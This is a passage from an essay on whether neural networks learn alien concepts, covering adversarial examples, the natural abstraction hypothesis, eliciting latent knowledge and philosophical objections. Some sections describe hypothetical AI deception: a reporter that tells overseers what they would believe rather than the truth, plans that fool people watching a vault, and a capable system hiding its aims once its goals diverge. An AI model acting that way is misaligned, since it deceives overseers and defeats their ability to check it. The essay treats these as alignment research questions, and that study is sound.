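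Davis is less pessimistic. He leans towards thinking that better and perhaps more expensive training can remove the squiggles, mainly because of an experiment in which pictures altered to mislead robust networks also changed people's judgements.

### From adversarial inputs to alien concepts

Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about the shape of a learned function. In a 2026 blog post about trust, the AI researcher David Krueger went further and treated adversarial inputs as a main piece of evidence that AI systems have alien concepts. He argued that when a person passes the bar exam, we can infer much about what else they can do, because we have long experience with people who pass exams. An AI system may have passed in some other way, so we can infer less from its result.

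Krueger used adversarial inputs to show how such inferences fail. A system can seem to grasp a concept firmly and still respond to features that people find incoherent or cannot perceive, and people generally cannot predict how it will go wrong. He wrote the post quickly, as one of a daily series, and did not argue in detail that the failures come from the system's concepts. When a reader suggested that differences in sensory processing might explain them instead, he called this a good point and said he knew of no research on the question.

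Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now also draw on language models. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes AI systems as "psychologically alien". One of its examples is that OpenAI's GPT-5 will write terrible prose that other language models judge delightful. This resembles an adversarial example in that machines and people disagree sharply about the same input. But it is evidence about taste, and two people can share the concept of good prose while disagreeing about a passage.

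The view can hold even if only a small fraction of a system's concepts are alien. A participant in one forum discussion argued that a small fraction would make alignment much harder, because safety depends on a system's concepts being very close to human ones and on our being confident that they are. As a rough illustration, if a system shares 99% of our concepts and an instruction depends on 50 of them, the chance that it shares all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, if mismatches are random. But they may well not be random, since concepts that people use constantly are probably easier to learn than rare ones. Many mismatches would also do no harm.

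### What an ontology gap would cost

John Wentworth, a leading proponent of the natural abstraction hypothesis, gives the fullest account of the problems that a gap between human and AI concepts would cause, though he thinks the gap is probably not that wide. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he tried to find a small change to his own beliefs that would turn them into Yudkowsky's. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis. He pointed to a passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use".

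Wentworth then described an extreme case, in which the system cannot faithfully represent human concepts. Developers could not give such a system human values or get it to do what people mean, because it could not represent those values or the meaning of people's words. If it aimed to keep humans around, it would be using its own concept of "humans", and it might replace us with something that fitted that concept but took fewer resources. Interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's reasoning from its internal workings, would yield only rough correlations that fail in new situations.

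In his account, the one remaining hope would be that corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system or switch it off, might be so natural an idea that even a very alien ontology could express it. Otherwise the problem would get worse with time, because a capable system could work out that its goals and ours were bound to diverge and would then have a reason to hide its aims.

Wentworth called this version oversimplified. If natural abstraction failed, he would expect a translation to exist but to be long in the system's internal language, so developers would need great precision to instil it. The difficulty grows quickly with length. A translation that takes 20 yes-or-no choices to specify is one of about a million possibilities, and one that takes 1,000 choices is one of about 10³⁰¹. Wentworth wrote that he would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable in a world where natural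 abstraction basically fails. He put the probability that Yudkowsky is right about this at perhaps 10–20%.

Yudkowsky narrowed the claim considerably in his reply. He said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an advanced AI, and he expected its concepts to noticeably resemble ours where they serve only to predict the natural world. He expected more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in reflective concepts, meaning those whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. His example of a reflective concept was the category "easy to understand". A system for which nothing takes effort might have no such category, or might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He regards both human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective.

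Yudkowsky also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether current training methods can reliably aim a system at any goal its builders choose. He doubts that they can, even if a reasonably short translation exists. On this view, a shared ontology would remove only one of the obstacles to alignment, and perhaps not the largest.

His reply makes the evidence from image classifiers harder to interpret, because birds and cats belong to the part of the world where he expects the most overlap. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, likewise treats everyday perceptual concepts as unlikely to become more alien as systems improve. Its author suggests that once a system can reliably pick out dogs, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. The author expects more divergence in physics and mathematics, where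 people keep replacing their own concepts with better ones. The author also expects more in concepts invented for a particular purpose, such as the pawn, since nobody would see a piece of wood as a pawn without the game of chess.

The essay's general reasons for expecting alien concepts do not depend on adversarial examples. There may be many ways of dividing up the world, and the one people use may depend a lot on human needs and brains. Other abstractions may be more useful for some tasks. The world's true structure may also be far from our everyday categories, in which case a system would move away from them as its model of the world improved.

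The argument that networks will do worse with human values because they get even birds wrong needs some reason to think that both failures would have the same cause. A bird classifier may use non-robust features because of the way it processes pixels. Those features would then be weak evidence about reflective concepts, which the classifier does not have at all.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also argues that a system with very advanced concepts would have great trouble explaining itself even if it tried, just as a modern physicist who turned up in the year 500 with a bag of electronics would struggle to explain how the devices worked. If the system were dishonest, people would find it harder to catch. Its concepts could also diverge from human ones suddenly. Developers might succeed in making a system defer to human beings, and the system might later reorganise its picture of the world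 so that "human being" was no longer one of its categories.

### Facts that a model does not report

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge concerns how a gap between human and network concepts would affect the answers we get from a network. In the vault example of Christiano and colleagues, a network called the predictor predicts the camera footage and must carry information about any tampering. To extract this information, developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple cases in which people can tell what happened.

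This training could produce a direct translator, which answers by translating the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the footage. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people occasionally mislabel a case, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

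When a plan deceives the people watching, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If the vault's AI chooses plans by the simulator's answers, it will favour plans that fool people.

Better labels do not remove the difficulty. Developers could have the same person plan the tampering and label the results, since the planner knows what happened. They could also give people AI assistants to help them understand the vault better. Training might then produce a reporter that simulates a better-informed person, who checks for every trick that people and their assistants can think of. This reporter would still miss a plan that exploits a fact about transistors that no human understands.

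Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was in the room. They call this an ontology mismatch, and it led them to treat the mapping between two models of the world as a separate problem.

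A mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours also undermines the idea of favouring simple reporters. The shortest description of the human simulator stays the same length however large the predictor's model of the world becomes, because the simulator needs only a model of how people reason and a way to read off the predicted footage. The shortest description of the direct translator can keep growing with the predictor's model, for instance as that model moves from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields. A penalty on length favours the translator while its description is shorter than the simulator's, and favours the simulator, the wrong reporter, once it is longer. This switch happens sooner the further the predictor's concepts are from ours.

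They thought a penalty on slow reporters was more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's inferences, while the simulator has to carry out a person's reasoning from the footage. They could not rule out that some well-chosen training set would make this advantage large enough. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a contest for solutions. The announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, listed severe "ontology mismatches" among the conditions that make the problem especially hard. One of several ideas described in ARC's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a translator depends on that state in detail. The counterexample is a simulator, which can pass this test by treating the state as a random number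 and using it to choose among the stories that fit what a person can see.

Christiano and his co-authors worry most about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognise what the network uses as abstractions at all. For example, the network might reason directly about "a messy tapestry of correlations" that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy. They do not expect the mismatch to look like one theory of physics replacing another. They wrote that the language models of 2021 might mostly use human concepts, or might do at least some of their thinking in ways that are "quite alien".

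### How far the parallel with non-robust features goes

The weak pixel patterns that image classifiers use could also fairly be described as a messy tapestry of correlations. The writers who come closest to connecting adversarial inputs with ELK each make only part of the connection. Krueger connects adversarial inputs to alien concepts but does not discuss ELK. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* connects alien concepts to ELK and warns that new concepts could break a working translator, but does not discuss adversarial inputs. Christiano and colleagues illustrate messy mismatches with language models. Combining these parts into one argument goes beyond what Krueger or the essay claims.

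The classifiers trained on relabelled pictures relied on patterns that no overseer could see. The predictor in the vault similarly relies on information that people cannot check.

But anyone can check a classifier's answer when it labels an ordinary photograph "frog", by looking at the photograph and seeing a frog. ELK is difficult because people cannot check the answer either, since the footage looks the same whether or not the diamond is in the room. The classifier also leaves nothing unreported, because its invisible patterns are evidence about which animal is in the picture, and its label names that animal.

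Adversarial examples fit ELK even less well, because the network seems to be mistaken about them. Christiano and his co-authors have no formal definition of knowledge, but one sign they look for is a feature of the network's computation that helps it perform well by reliably tracking some fact. The predictor passes this test for the missing diamond, because it needs that fact to predict the footage, but there is no evidence that GoogLeNet passed it for the altered panda.

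Even an honest reporter could hardly have told the matched photographs apart if it read only the second-to-last layer of a standard network. Earlier layers may have kept more information about which photograph was which, but the reporter would have had to find it there.

Non-robust features could still make a reporter fail. Suppose it recognises tampering by a faint pattern in the predictor's internal state and is right about every plan the engineers test. A search for plans that this reporter approves would favour those that lack the pattern, much as an attacker's search finds the small changes that mislead a classifier. The reporter would then miss tampering even though its concept of tampering matched ours. Better translation would not prevent this. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether enough capacity and data would make a network robust to this kind of failure.

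Image classifiers are an easy case for translating a network's concepts into human ones. Christiano and his co-authors think ELK is hard when a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of what goes on inside the network. In a classifier such as ResNet-50, the score for "frog" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. So even if a network recognised frogs entirely by patterns people can't see, the human category would be simple to read off, because people supplied the categories during training. A network that learns by predicting camera footage gets no such labels, and the MIT experiments did not include such a network.

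## The reply from natural and convergent abstractions

If a network trained without human labels has concepts like ours, the resemblance can't come from the labels. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis think it comes from the world, whose structure makes some concepts useful to almost any mind. A more cautious reply, published in 2026, is that the resemblance comes from pressures that people and networks share, and may not last when those pressures change. Supporters of both replies accept the MIT results but dispute what they imply.

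### What the hypothesis claims

For Wentworth, an abstraction is a summary that leaves out nearly all of a thing's detail but keeps whatever helps to predict things far away from it. Callum McDougall's *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) gives the example of an astronomer who treats a star as a single point with a mass. This is enough to predict a planet's orbit, and it works just as well for other distant bodies. The astronomer could not use it to predict when the star will explode, so even a very good abstraction is useful for only some questions.

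McDougall, who wrote the post during a training programme for alignment researchers, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. The physical world abstracts well, meaning that the information about a system that matters far away has far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. These low-dimensional summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Minds of many different designs will converge on them.

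Each claim could fail without the others. Wentworth tested the first on a simulated network of variables with randomly chosen connections. He took two distant groups of 110 variables each and found that the statistical relationship between them had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This result supports the first claim for systems of this kind, but it isn't evidence for or against the second, because nobody has everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

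The MIT experiments are evidence for one of the second and third claims and against the other. Networks of different designs learned many of the same invisible patterns, which is a form of convergence, but people do not use those patterns.

John Maxwell, a commenter on Wentworth's work, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. On the "unique" version, there is one definitive set of natural abstractions, and people and AI systems will arrive at it. On the "useful" version, there are several workable sets, but few enough that a system that learns widely will probably learn ours along with others. The unique version would make alignment much easier. Under the useful version, someone still has to find out which of the system's abstractions are the human ones.

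Differences between cultures count against the unique version. McDougall mentions Polynesian navigators, whose navigational concepts are so different from those of modern sailors that each group has trouble understanding the other. Human minds resemble each other much more than they resemble AI systems, so such differences should be rare if only one set of abstractions were natural. The useful version can accommodate them, because there are a limited number of ways to navigate at sea and a culture's tools and aims determine which one it uses.

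In a comment on McDougall's post, Wentworth gave a probability of at least 85% that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less sure about human values themselves, mainly because they can differ widely between cultures. This uncertainty brings him closer to Yudkowsky on values.

### The valley of confused abstractions

Supporters of the hypothesis need to explain why image classifiers nevertheless use such odd cues. The usual explanation comes from Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Evan Hubinger (2019) described Olah's ideas in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, when Olah was leading a team at OpenAI. Olah drew a curve showing how easily people can understand models of different strengths.

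The curve starts high, because people can read the coefficients of a very simple model such as a linear regression. It then falls into what people now call the "valley of confused abstractions", where models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations instead. As models get stronger, their concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. Olah had found, for example, that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to understand than the earlier, weaker AlexNet. He expected the curve to peak at around human-level performance and then fall, as models moved on to concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

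If the classifiers in the MIT experiments were in the valley, their reliance on invisible patterns would be a weakness that better models would lose. The curve also includes alien concepts, but only beyond human level. Hubinger suspected that even this final drop in interpretability might be avoidable if AI systems helped people inspect the model.

McDougall uses the valley to explain two other awkward findings. Some single neurons respond to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs, and he suggests that a larger network might separate these concepts. Many classifiers also rely more on texture than on shape. He points out that they learn from still pictures, while our ancestors had to notice a large predator leaping at them before they could make out the texture of its fur. Wentworth added that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, would tend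 to favour repeating patterns anyway.

These explanations are plausible, but people can use the valley to explain away almost any failure unless someone says in advance where a model stands on the curve. Olah himself has warned against taking the curve too seriously. In a reply to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about language models, he wrote that he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition. He still thought there was some trend behind it, though he called his observations unsystematic. He had found a model of handwritten digits with no hidden layer easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer very hard, and larger image models somewhat easier again.

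Olah offered other explanations for the trend. Weaker models may have memorised more of their training data, which could make their features harder to interpret. They may represent more features in each layer than it has dimensions. Or the pattern may be specific to vision. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the valley exists for language models, since people find the smallest ones easier to understand than large ones.

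*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested directly for the expected rise and did not find it. The paper compared vision models that differed in size, design, training method and amount of data. None of these differences significantly affected how well people could interpret individual units. Crisp concepts might still be spread over many units, where this test would miss them, but the result weakens the best evidence for the upward part of the curve.

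Daniel Filan had made a related criticism in a review of Hubinger's post. He argued that classifiers may appear to use near-human concepts, but it is hard to be confident about what those concepts are without knowing how the network builds them. If researchers search widely enough for the image that most excites a neuron, they get bizarre, unrecognizable images. Filan also noted that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. People understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists cannot identify them from the wiring of a brain.

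### McDougall's reading of the MIT experiments

McDougall does not think the conclusion of Ilyas and his co-authors is a serious problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis. He grants that it looks like a problem, because they describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon and found that different architectures share the patterns behind them.

McDougall's argument rests on the group's simplified case of two bell-shaped clouds. The ordinary classifier's boundary passes very close to the centre of each cloud. Adversarial training rotates it to a more natural-looking position, more nearly perpendicular to the line between the centres. McDougall concludes that the shape of the data led the classifier to misidentify the dimensions that matter to people. He calls this another case of confused abstraction, caused by the data rather than by a weak model or an unsuitable design.

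The word "misidentify" is doing a lot of work here. Take the earlier numerical example, with centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary classifier's boundary passes only 0.20 from each centre, whereas a boundary at right angles to the line between the centres would pass 1.00 away. But the ordinary boundary classifies more inputs correctly. Its accuracy is

Φ(√2) ≈ 92%

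while the natural-looking boundary gets

Φ(1.01) ≈ 84%

The classifier has therefore not made a mistake about the task it was given. No classifier can do better on these two clouds.

This example fits Olah's valley poorly. Models in the valley learn confused abstractions because they are too weak to express the right concept, and he expected them to improve as they got stronger. In this example, the boundary is already the best one, so a stronger model would not move it. More data from the same clouds would only let the model locate it more exactly.

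McDougall partly concedes the point. He strongly agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that models will be both robust and interpretable only if developers explicitly build human priors into training. He does not think more data alone would fully solve the problem, because the kind of data is what matters, and countless human concepts are missing from the available data. He suggests rewarding models during training for being interpretable.

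How much this weakens his reply depends on what he thinks is missing. If photographs leave out facts about the world, such as how a tiger moves, then richer data could supply them and the hypothesis would stand. McDougall argues this way about texture, and expects models trained on video to pay more attention to shape. But if what is missing is information about people, the concession weakens his reply much more. The third claim is that minds of many designs will converge on human abstractions because of how the world is. A model that reaches those abstractions only after someone has trained it to be understandable to people is no evidence for that claim.

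A better defence follows from how the hypothesis defines an abstraction. A natural abstraction should help to predict many distant things, as a star's mass does, but the classifiers had to predict only a label. An invisible pattern that helps a network answer "frog" may not help to predict anything else about the frog, such as where it will jump or what it eats. If so, the pattern is not a natural abstraction, and a system that had to predict all these things would have much less use for it.

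This defence works, but if label prediction is too narrow a task to reveal natural abstractions, supporters also cannot count human-looking features in the same classifiers as evidence for them. They would have to look at systems with broader tasks. McDougall mentions CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to connect pictures with text. One of its neurons responds to photographs and sketches of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider", which he takes as support for at least a weak form of the hypothesis.

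### Data, priors and unfamiliar concepts

McDougall also wrote that AI systems will develop abstractions like ours only if they start from similar priors, the expectations a learner has before it sees any data. Wentworth replied that this is technically true, but that data should completely outweigh the prior for an extremely wide range of priors.

Simple arithmetic shows why he is confident. Suppose a learner initially considers a human concept a million times less likely to be right than an alien rival, but each observation is twice as probable under the human concept as under the rival. After 20 observations the odds are about even, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. After 40, they are about a million to one in favour of the human concept.

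The calculation assumes that the observations favour the human concept. If they fit both concepts equally well, the odds never change, and if they fit the rival better, more data shifts the odds towards the rival. Labelled photographs seem to fit the rival better, at least for the cues. Invisible patterns help to predict the labels, so training on more photographs should make a classifier rely on them more. This fits the finding by Tsipras and his co-authors that adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy once data are plentiful.

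So Wentworth's remark is not enough to defend McDougall's reading of the experiments. The remark is more convincing for a system that learns about its whole environment, where a concept like "frog" would help with many predictions at once.

Wentworth accepts that different data will produce different concepts. People who have never met snow will probably have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. He expects that people will likewise be able to recognise and use most AI concepts, even unfamiliar ones, at least until systems have enough computing power to handle abstractions that would not fit in a human brain.

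Olah similarly wrote, in reply to Hubinger's post, that he had learned a great deal about telling dog breeds apart by studying image classifiers. He hoped that people could also learn, with effort, the abstractions of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. He expects that as models improve, their abstractions will be very useful to anyone who learns them, but increasingly hard to learn.

It is unclear whether non-robust features are concepts of this learnable kind. A person can see a new way to distinguish terriers once someone points it out, as with snow. But nobody could hold in mind a faint pattern spread over 150,000 pixel values, even though the thing it indicates, a frog, is familiar. These patterns may only be cues, in which case people's inability to see them does not count against Wentworth's claim, which is about concepts.

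### Convergence without a guarantee

The second reply drops the claim that the world alone determines which abstractions a mind will use. The 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* begins with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved very similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to move fast through water without wasting energy, and much the same shape solves that problem. The shape is also contingent, because it requires a backbone, which evolved only once and might not have evolved at all. Squid and octopuses, which lack one, hunt in the same sea with entirely different bodies.

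The author thinks abstractions behave similarly. Different learners should converge if they have similar data, pressures and goals, and if only a limited range of solutions works.

One of these pressures is that computation uses energy, so any learner benefits from a shorter description. Describing an apple's atoms exactly would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a learner that treats the apple as one object often needs only a few, such as its position and momentum. The author therefore expects very different minds to share arithmetic, geometry and the idea of a solid object. Aliens who lived at our scale would probably also have concepts like containers, tools and paths, but they would need to study people before they had concepts like money or promises.

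Image classifiers are the author's main example of fairly shallow agreement. A standard classifier and a person agree about apples in ordinary photographs, but the classifier can label an adversarial image a toaster when it still looks like an apple to us. The agreement can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive the classifier, because a search for the most apple-like picture produces something that people would not choose.

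The author then points to a classifier by Fort and a colleague that has to give consistent answers for a picture at several resolutions. The attacks that still work on it change pictures in ways that people recognise. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for instance, the attack makes it green and adds spikes. The author concludes that networks trained on internet pictures do converge on human-like concepts of elephants and mountains, but only if their design includes a constraint like this.

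Other work suggests that design and training matter. In language models, *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that the type of attention mechanism, which controls how a model combines information from different words, has more effect than model size on how concentrated the model's internal circuits are. But this finding is about where a computation takes place, and two models could hold the same concept in different places. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* reports that training on many tasks brings models' representations closer together, but that fine-tuning on certain tasks can stop a model from fitting new items into its representations.

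### Why goodness is the hard case

The author cares about the distinction because AI systems might have a concept of goodness. Some people believe that training gave Claude Opus 3, a language model by Anthropic, a fairly general abstraction of what is good. If that abstraction is natural in the strong sense, it should stay close to ours even when a much more capable system acts on it. Handing important decisions to such systems would then be safer. Retraining a good system to serve narrower goals might even be dangerous.

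If the abstraction is merely convergent, the model might agree with people about goodness in very many cases and still have learned something slightly different. The difference would do little harm in conversation, but it could matter a great deal once a system searched for the action that scored highest on its own idea of goodness, just as searching for the picture a model rates most apple-like leads away from pictures of apples. The author therefore worries about further reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour, and about plans that rely on a model's values to guide its successors. The author does not claim to know whether goodness is a natural abstraction or merely a convergent one.

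This is close to Davis's worry about squiggles, except that squiggles are errors, which better training might remove. On the convergent view, a system might have learned its concept perfectly well, but its circumstances led it to a concept different from ours.

Several readers of the post were not sure that the two hypotheses differ. One objected that the author had not shown how abstractions that belong to the world differ from those shared by learners under similar pressure. This reader thought the pressures that matter are the need to predict well and the need to save time and memory, which practically every learner faces. If so, any abstraction that is convergent under these pressures is also natural, and the hypotheses differ only when agreement needs some further condition, such as a particular architecture or a human-like social life. The same reader guessed that "good" is not a natural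 abstraction.

Another reader suggested that the two hypotheses differ in what they assume about how similarity is measured. Things that cluster on one measure may not cluster on another. For example, two nearly black colours, one slightly red and the other slightly blue, contain almost the same amounts of red, green and blue light, but their hues are a third of the way round the colour wheel from each other. On this reading, the natural abstraction hypothesis requires the world to favour one measure of similarity, while the convergent hypothesis requires only that different learners happen to use similar ones.

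A third participant replied that research on natural abstractions avoids the problem by using information theory, which does not depend on a choice of measure. As an example, they took points from two overlapping sources and distorted the picture until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the points still involved two sources, which a learner could find. This shows that some concepts survive a change of measure, but not that human concepts such as goodness do.

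### Observations that would tell the views apart

Agreement on ordinary photographs cannot decide between the views, because everyone expects it. Agreement between networks cannot decide between them either. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes studies in which more powerful models had more similar representations, but EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports researchers' doubts about what the similarity scores mean. Even if the scores are sound, networks can resemble each other without resembling us, as they did in the MIT experiments.

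The multi-resolution classifier suggests a better test, because both replies can cite it as support. Its designers built the constraint in, so the 2026 post treats it as evidence that human-like concepts depend on architecture. But an elephant also remains an elephant as we walk towards it and its image grows. Someone who favours natural abstractions could say that the constraint merely supplied a fact about the world that is missing from still photographs.

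Researchers could therefore train networks of several very different designs on long videos in which objects approach, recede and interact, without human labels or any built-in rule about resolution. They could then search for small changes to the input that alter how each network identifies an object, and show the results to people.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, people should increasingly recognise these changes as the networks get more capable, whatever their design. If abstractions are only convergent, people should recognise the changes from some designs but not others, even when the networks were trained on the same data and predict equally well. The alien-concepts view would gain the most support if the changes stayed unrecognisable across all the designs, especially if they also transferred from one network to another. That would suggest that capable networks share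 a way of recognising objects that people do not use.

Even a clear result would leave part of Yudkowsky's position untested, because he expects the sharpest differences in reflective concepts and would not be surprised if a system's concept of an elephant resembled ours. To test his view, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with concepts such as goodness or "easy to understand", and compare what a system ranks highest with what people would choose. This would be much harder to judge than whether a picture shows an elephant, because people often disagree about what is good, and a capable system might find cases that persuade them without being good.

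## The objection that the inference goes too far

A critic can accept every measurement in the MIT experiments and still deny that networks have alien concepts. The argument for alien concepts relies on inferences from patterns in photographs to the boundaries of a network's categories, from those boundaries to its concepts, and from image classifiers to far more capable systems. Philosophers and forum commenters have objected to each of these inferences.

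### Signal, noise and artefacts

Early critics thought that the invisible patterns were noise a network had memorised, while Ilyas and his co-authors argued that they were real structure in the data. Buckner points out that they could instead be artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that appear when an instrument interacts with the world.

Lens flares in a photograph, for example, carry information about where a light source is and how strong it is. But as Buckner notes, their appearance depends as much on the lens and its filters as on the light, and a person standing beside the camera would not see them. Although the flares are not part of the landscape, a program could use them to guess fairly well whether the sun was near the edge of the picture.

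His other main comparison comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies, a sum called a Fourier series. The method has trouble wherever the signal jumps. For a signal that switches abruptly between −1 and 1, the series is

(4/π) · [ sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + … ]

Just after the jump to 1, the sum of the waves overshoots to about 1.18. The peak comes a twentieth of a cycle after the jump with five waves and a five-hundredth of a cycle after it with 125, but its height stays at about 1.18. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, accurately shows where the signal jumps but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

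Whether that matters depends on the purpose. In Buckner's example, a researcher who wants the frequency of a heartbeat may find the overshoot helpful because it emphasises the sharp changes in the recording. But someone who used the same curve to read the heart's voltage and calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

Artefacts can predict things because something in the world triggers them. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him a migraine aura, a jagged, shimmering arc that spreads across the field of vision. During his time in Germany he had these auras nowhere else, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

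This limits what the experiment with wrong labels can prove. The experiment shows that the patterns are not just noise, but it would give the same result if they were artefacts that the animals in the pictures reliably triggered.

The fact that different networks share the patterns is also less decisive than it seems, because networks with similar designs may produce similar patterns. Sociologists often trust a result more when several different methods lead to it, which they call triangulation, and Buckner recommends doing the same with networks. But he adds that we don't yet know which design choices produce which patterns, so we don't know which choices to vary.

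He also suggests asking what an intervention would change. Migraine medicine would remove the aura but leave the forest as it was. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives an example of how this could work for pictures. A classifier might recognise sweaters by a typical texture that people ignore, probably because other features are more predictive and easier to see from far away. The texture would belong to the sweater if it changed whenever the knit did, but it would look more like an artefact if it changed only with a different camera or network.

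### The riddle of induction

Buckner connects the problem to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet we expect emeralds to stay green after t rather than turn blue, and the observations alone do not justify that preference.

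The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but so can the definition of "green". If "bleen" means blue before t or green after it, then a person who grew up with these words could define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards", and green would then be the odd concept. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits of classification. W. V. Quine replied that we have this habit because evolution shaped our senses to notice features that helped our ancestors survive.

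Non-robust features are unnatural in Quine's sense, because people do not respond to them. But Quine never showed that science should avoid such features, and he expected mature sciences to gradually abandon our untrained sense of similarity. Buckner therefore thinks that some features no person can grasp may be good ones for science.

Protein folding is his speculative example. In its first prediction contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that networks may do well at such tasks by detecting "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein chain, which could be as hard for people to understand as non-robust features.

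He also compares networks to animals with four types of colour-detecting cell instead of our usual three. A patch of a bird's plumage may look dull to us but striking to a potential mate, because it has a real colour contrast that we need instruments to detect.

Buckner thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the late stages of a network's processing contain some artefacts, but he does not claim that the patterns in the MIT experiments are artefacts. He thinks we should find out whether they are before we rely on them or dismiss them. The answer may also depend on our aims. Lens flares usually spoil a shot, but Buckner mentions a *Star Trek* film whose director wanted them.

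Goodman's riddle also lends some support to the claim that networks learn alien concepts. A learner that used "grue" would agree with us about every emerald until time t, much as a standard classifier agrees with us about ordinary photographs but differs on other inputs. Agreement on past cases can therefore never rule out alien concepts. But this is true with or without adversarial examples, so the riddle shows only that such concepts are possible.

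If the patterns are artefacts, a network that relies on them will still misclassify pictures, but engineers may be able to remove the cause. For example, early image generators produced faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these to the way one operation moved across the picture in fixed steps, and reduced them by changing the operation, without having to give the generator better concepts.

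### Different senses and the same concept

A commenter on Krueger's post *Reasons not to trust AI* questioned whether adversarial failures come from alien concepts, since they might come only from differences in how people and machines process sensory input. The commenter thought a sensory difference might be fixable and was less likely to make very advanced systems misbehave, whereas a mismatch between ontologies could be impossible to fix.

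A blind person and a sighted person can both know what a dog is. The blind person recognises dogs by their bark, their smell and the feel of their fur, while the sighted person mostly goes by shape. A recording of a bark might fool the blind person, and a cardboard cut-out across the street might fool the sighted person. The two would therefore say "dog" in different situations, especially when someone was trying to fool them.

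They still share the concept of a dog. Both expect dogs to have puppies, need food and sometimes bite, and both would stop calling something a dog if they discovered the loudspeaker or the cardboard.

In the alien-concepts argument, classifying different pictures as cats amounts to having a different concept of a cat. By the same reasoning, a blind person would have an alien concept of a dog. For the network's concept to be alien, something more must differ, such as what the network predicts about a cat or what would change its answer.

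Freiesleben similarly distinguishes two roles that concepts play. One is to sort things into those the concept applies to and those it doesn't. The other is to make certain tasks possible, as when a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Adversarial examples test the first role but provide little evidence about the second, because a classifier has hardly any tasks besides sorting.

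Freiesleben also separates the features that define a class from those that only indicate it. A sweater's shape helps to define it. Its pleats and texture only indicate it, and people use the pleats as a cue but not the texture. Other features, such as the background in a particular set of photographs, may coincide with the label only by chance. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some non-human concepts, but he is willing to call the texture itself a concept. A network could use an unfamiliar concept of a texture to recognise sweaters, a familiar category.

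In his view, adversarial examples show most clearly that networks often fail to learn which features should take priority. Even if the texture in a picture of a panda strongly suggests a gibbon, the network should classify the animal by its shape. Some models also fail to account for causation. People with more pets may be more likely to repay loans, but buying a bird does not make anyone more creditworthy. Researchers have nevertheless fooled a loan model with such a change.

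The same commenter on Krueger's post described a person who sometimes has auditory hallucinations but never visual ones. Such a person sensibly trusts her eyes more than her ears. A classifier that lets a faint texture overrule an obvious shape has failed to weigh its evidence in this way. This fault is neither purely sensory nor a difference in what "panda" means.

Some philosophers avoid the choice between human and alien concepts. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that networks develop internal structures that sometimes function like concepts. As Freiesleben summarises the view, these structures can support the right inferences in some settings but lack a concept's meaning and its connections to other concepts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. Boge worries that a network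 may instead be actually smart, succeeding by tracking features of the world that researchers cannot see. He can accept that networks use unfamiliar features without granting that they have concepts.

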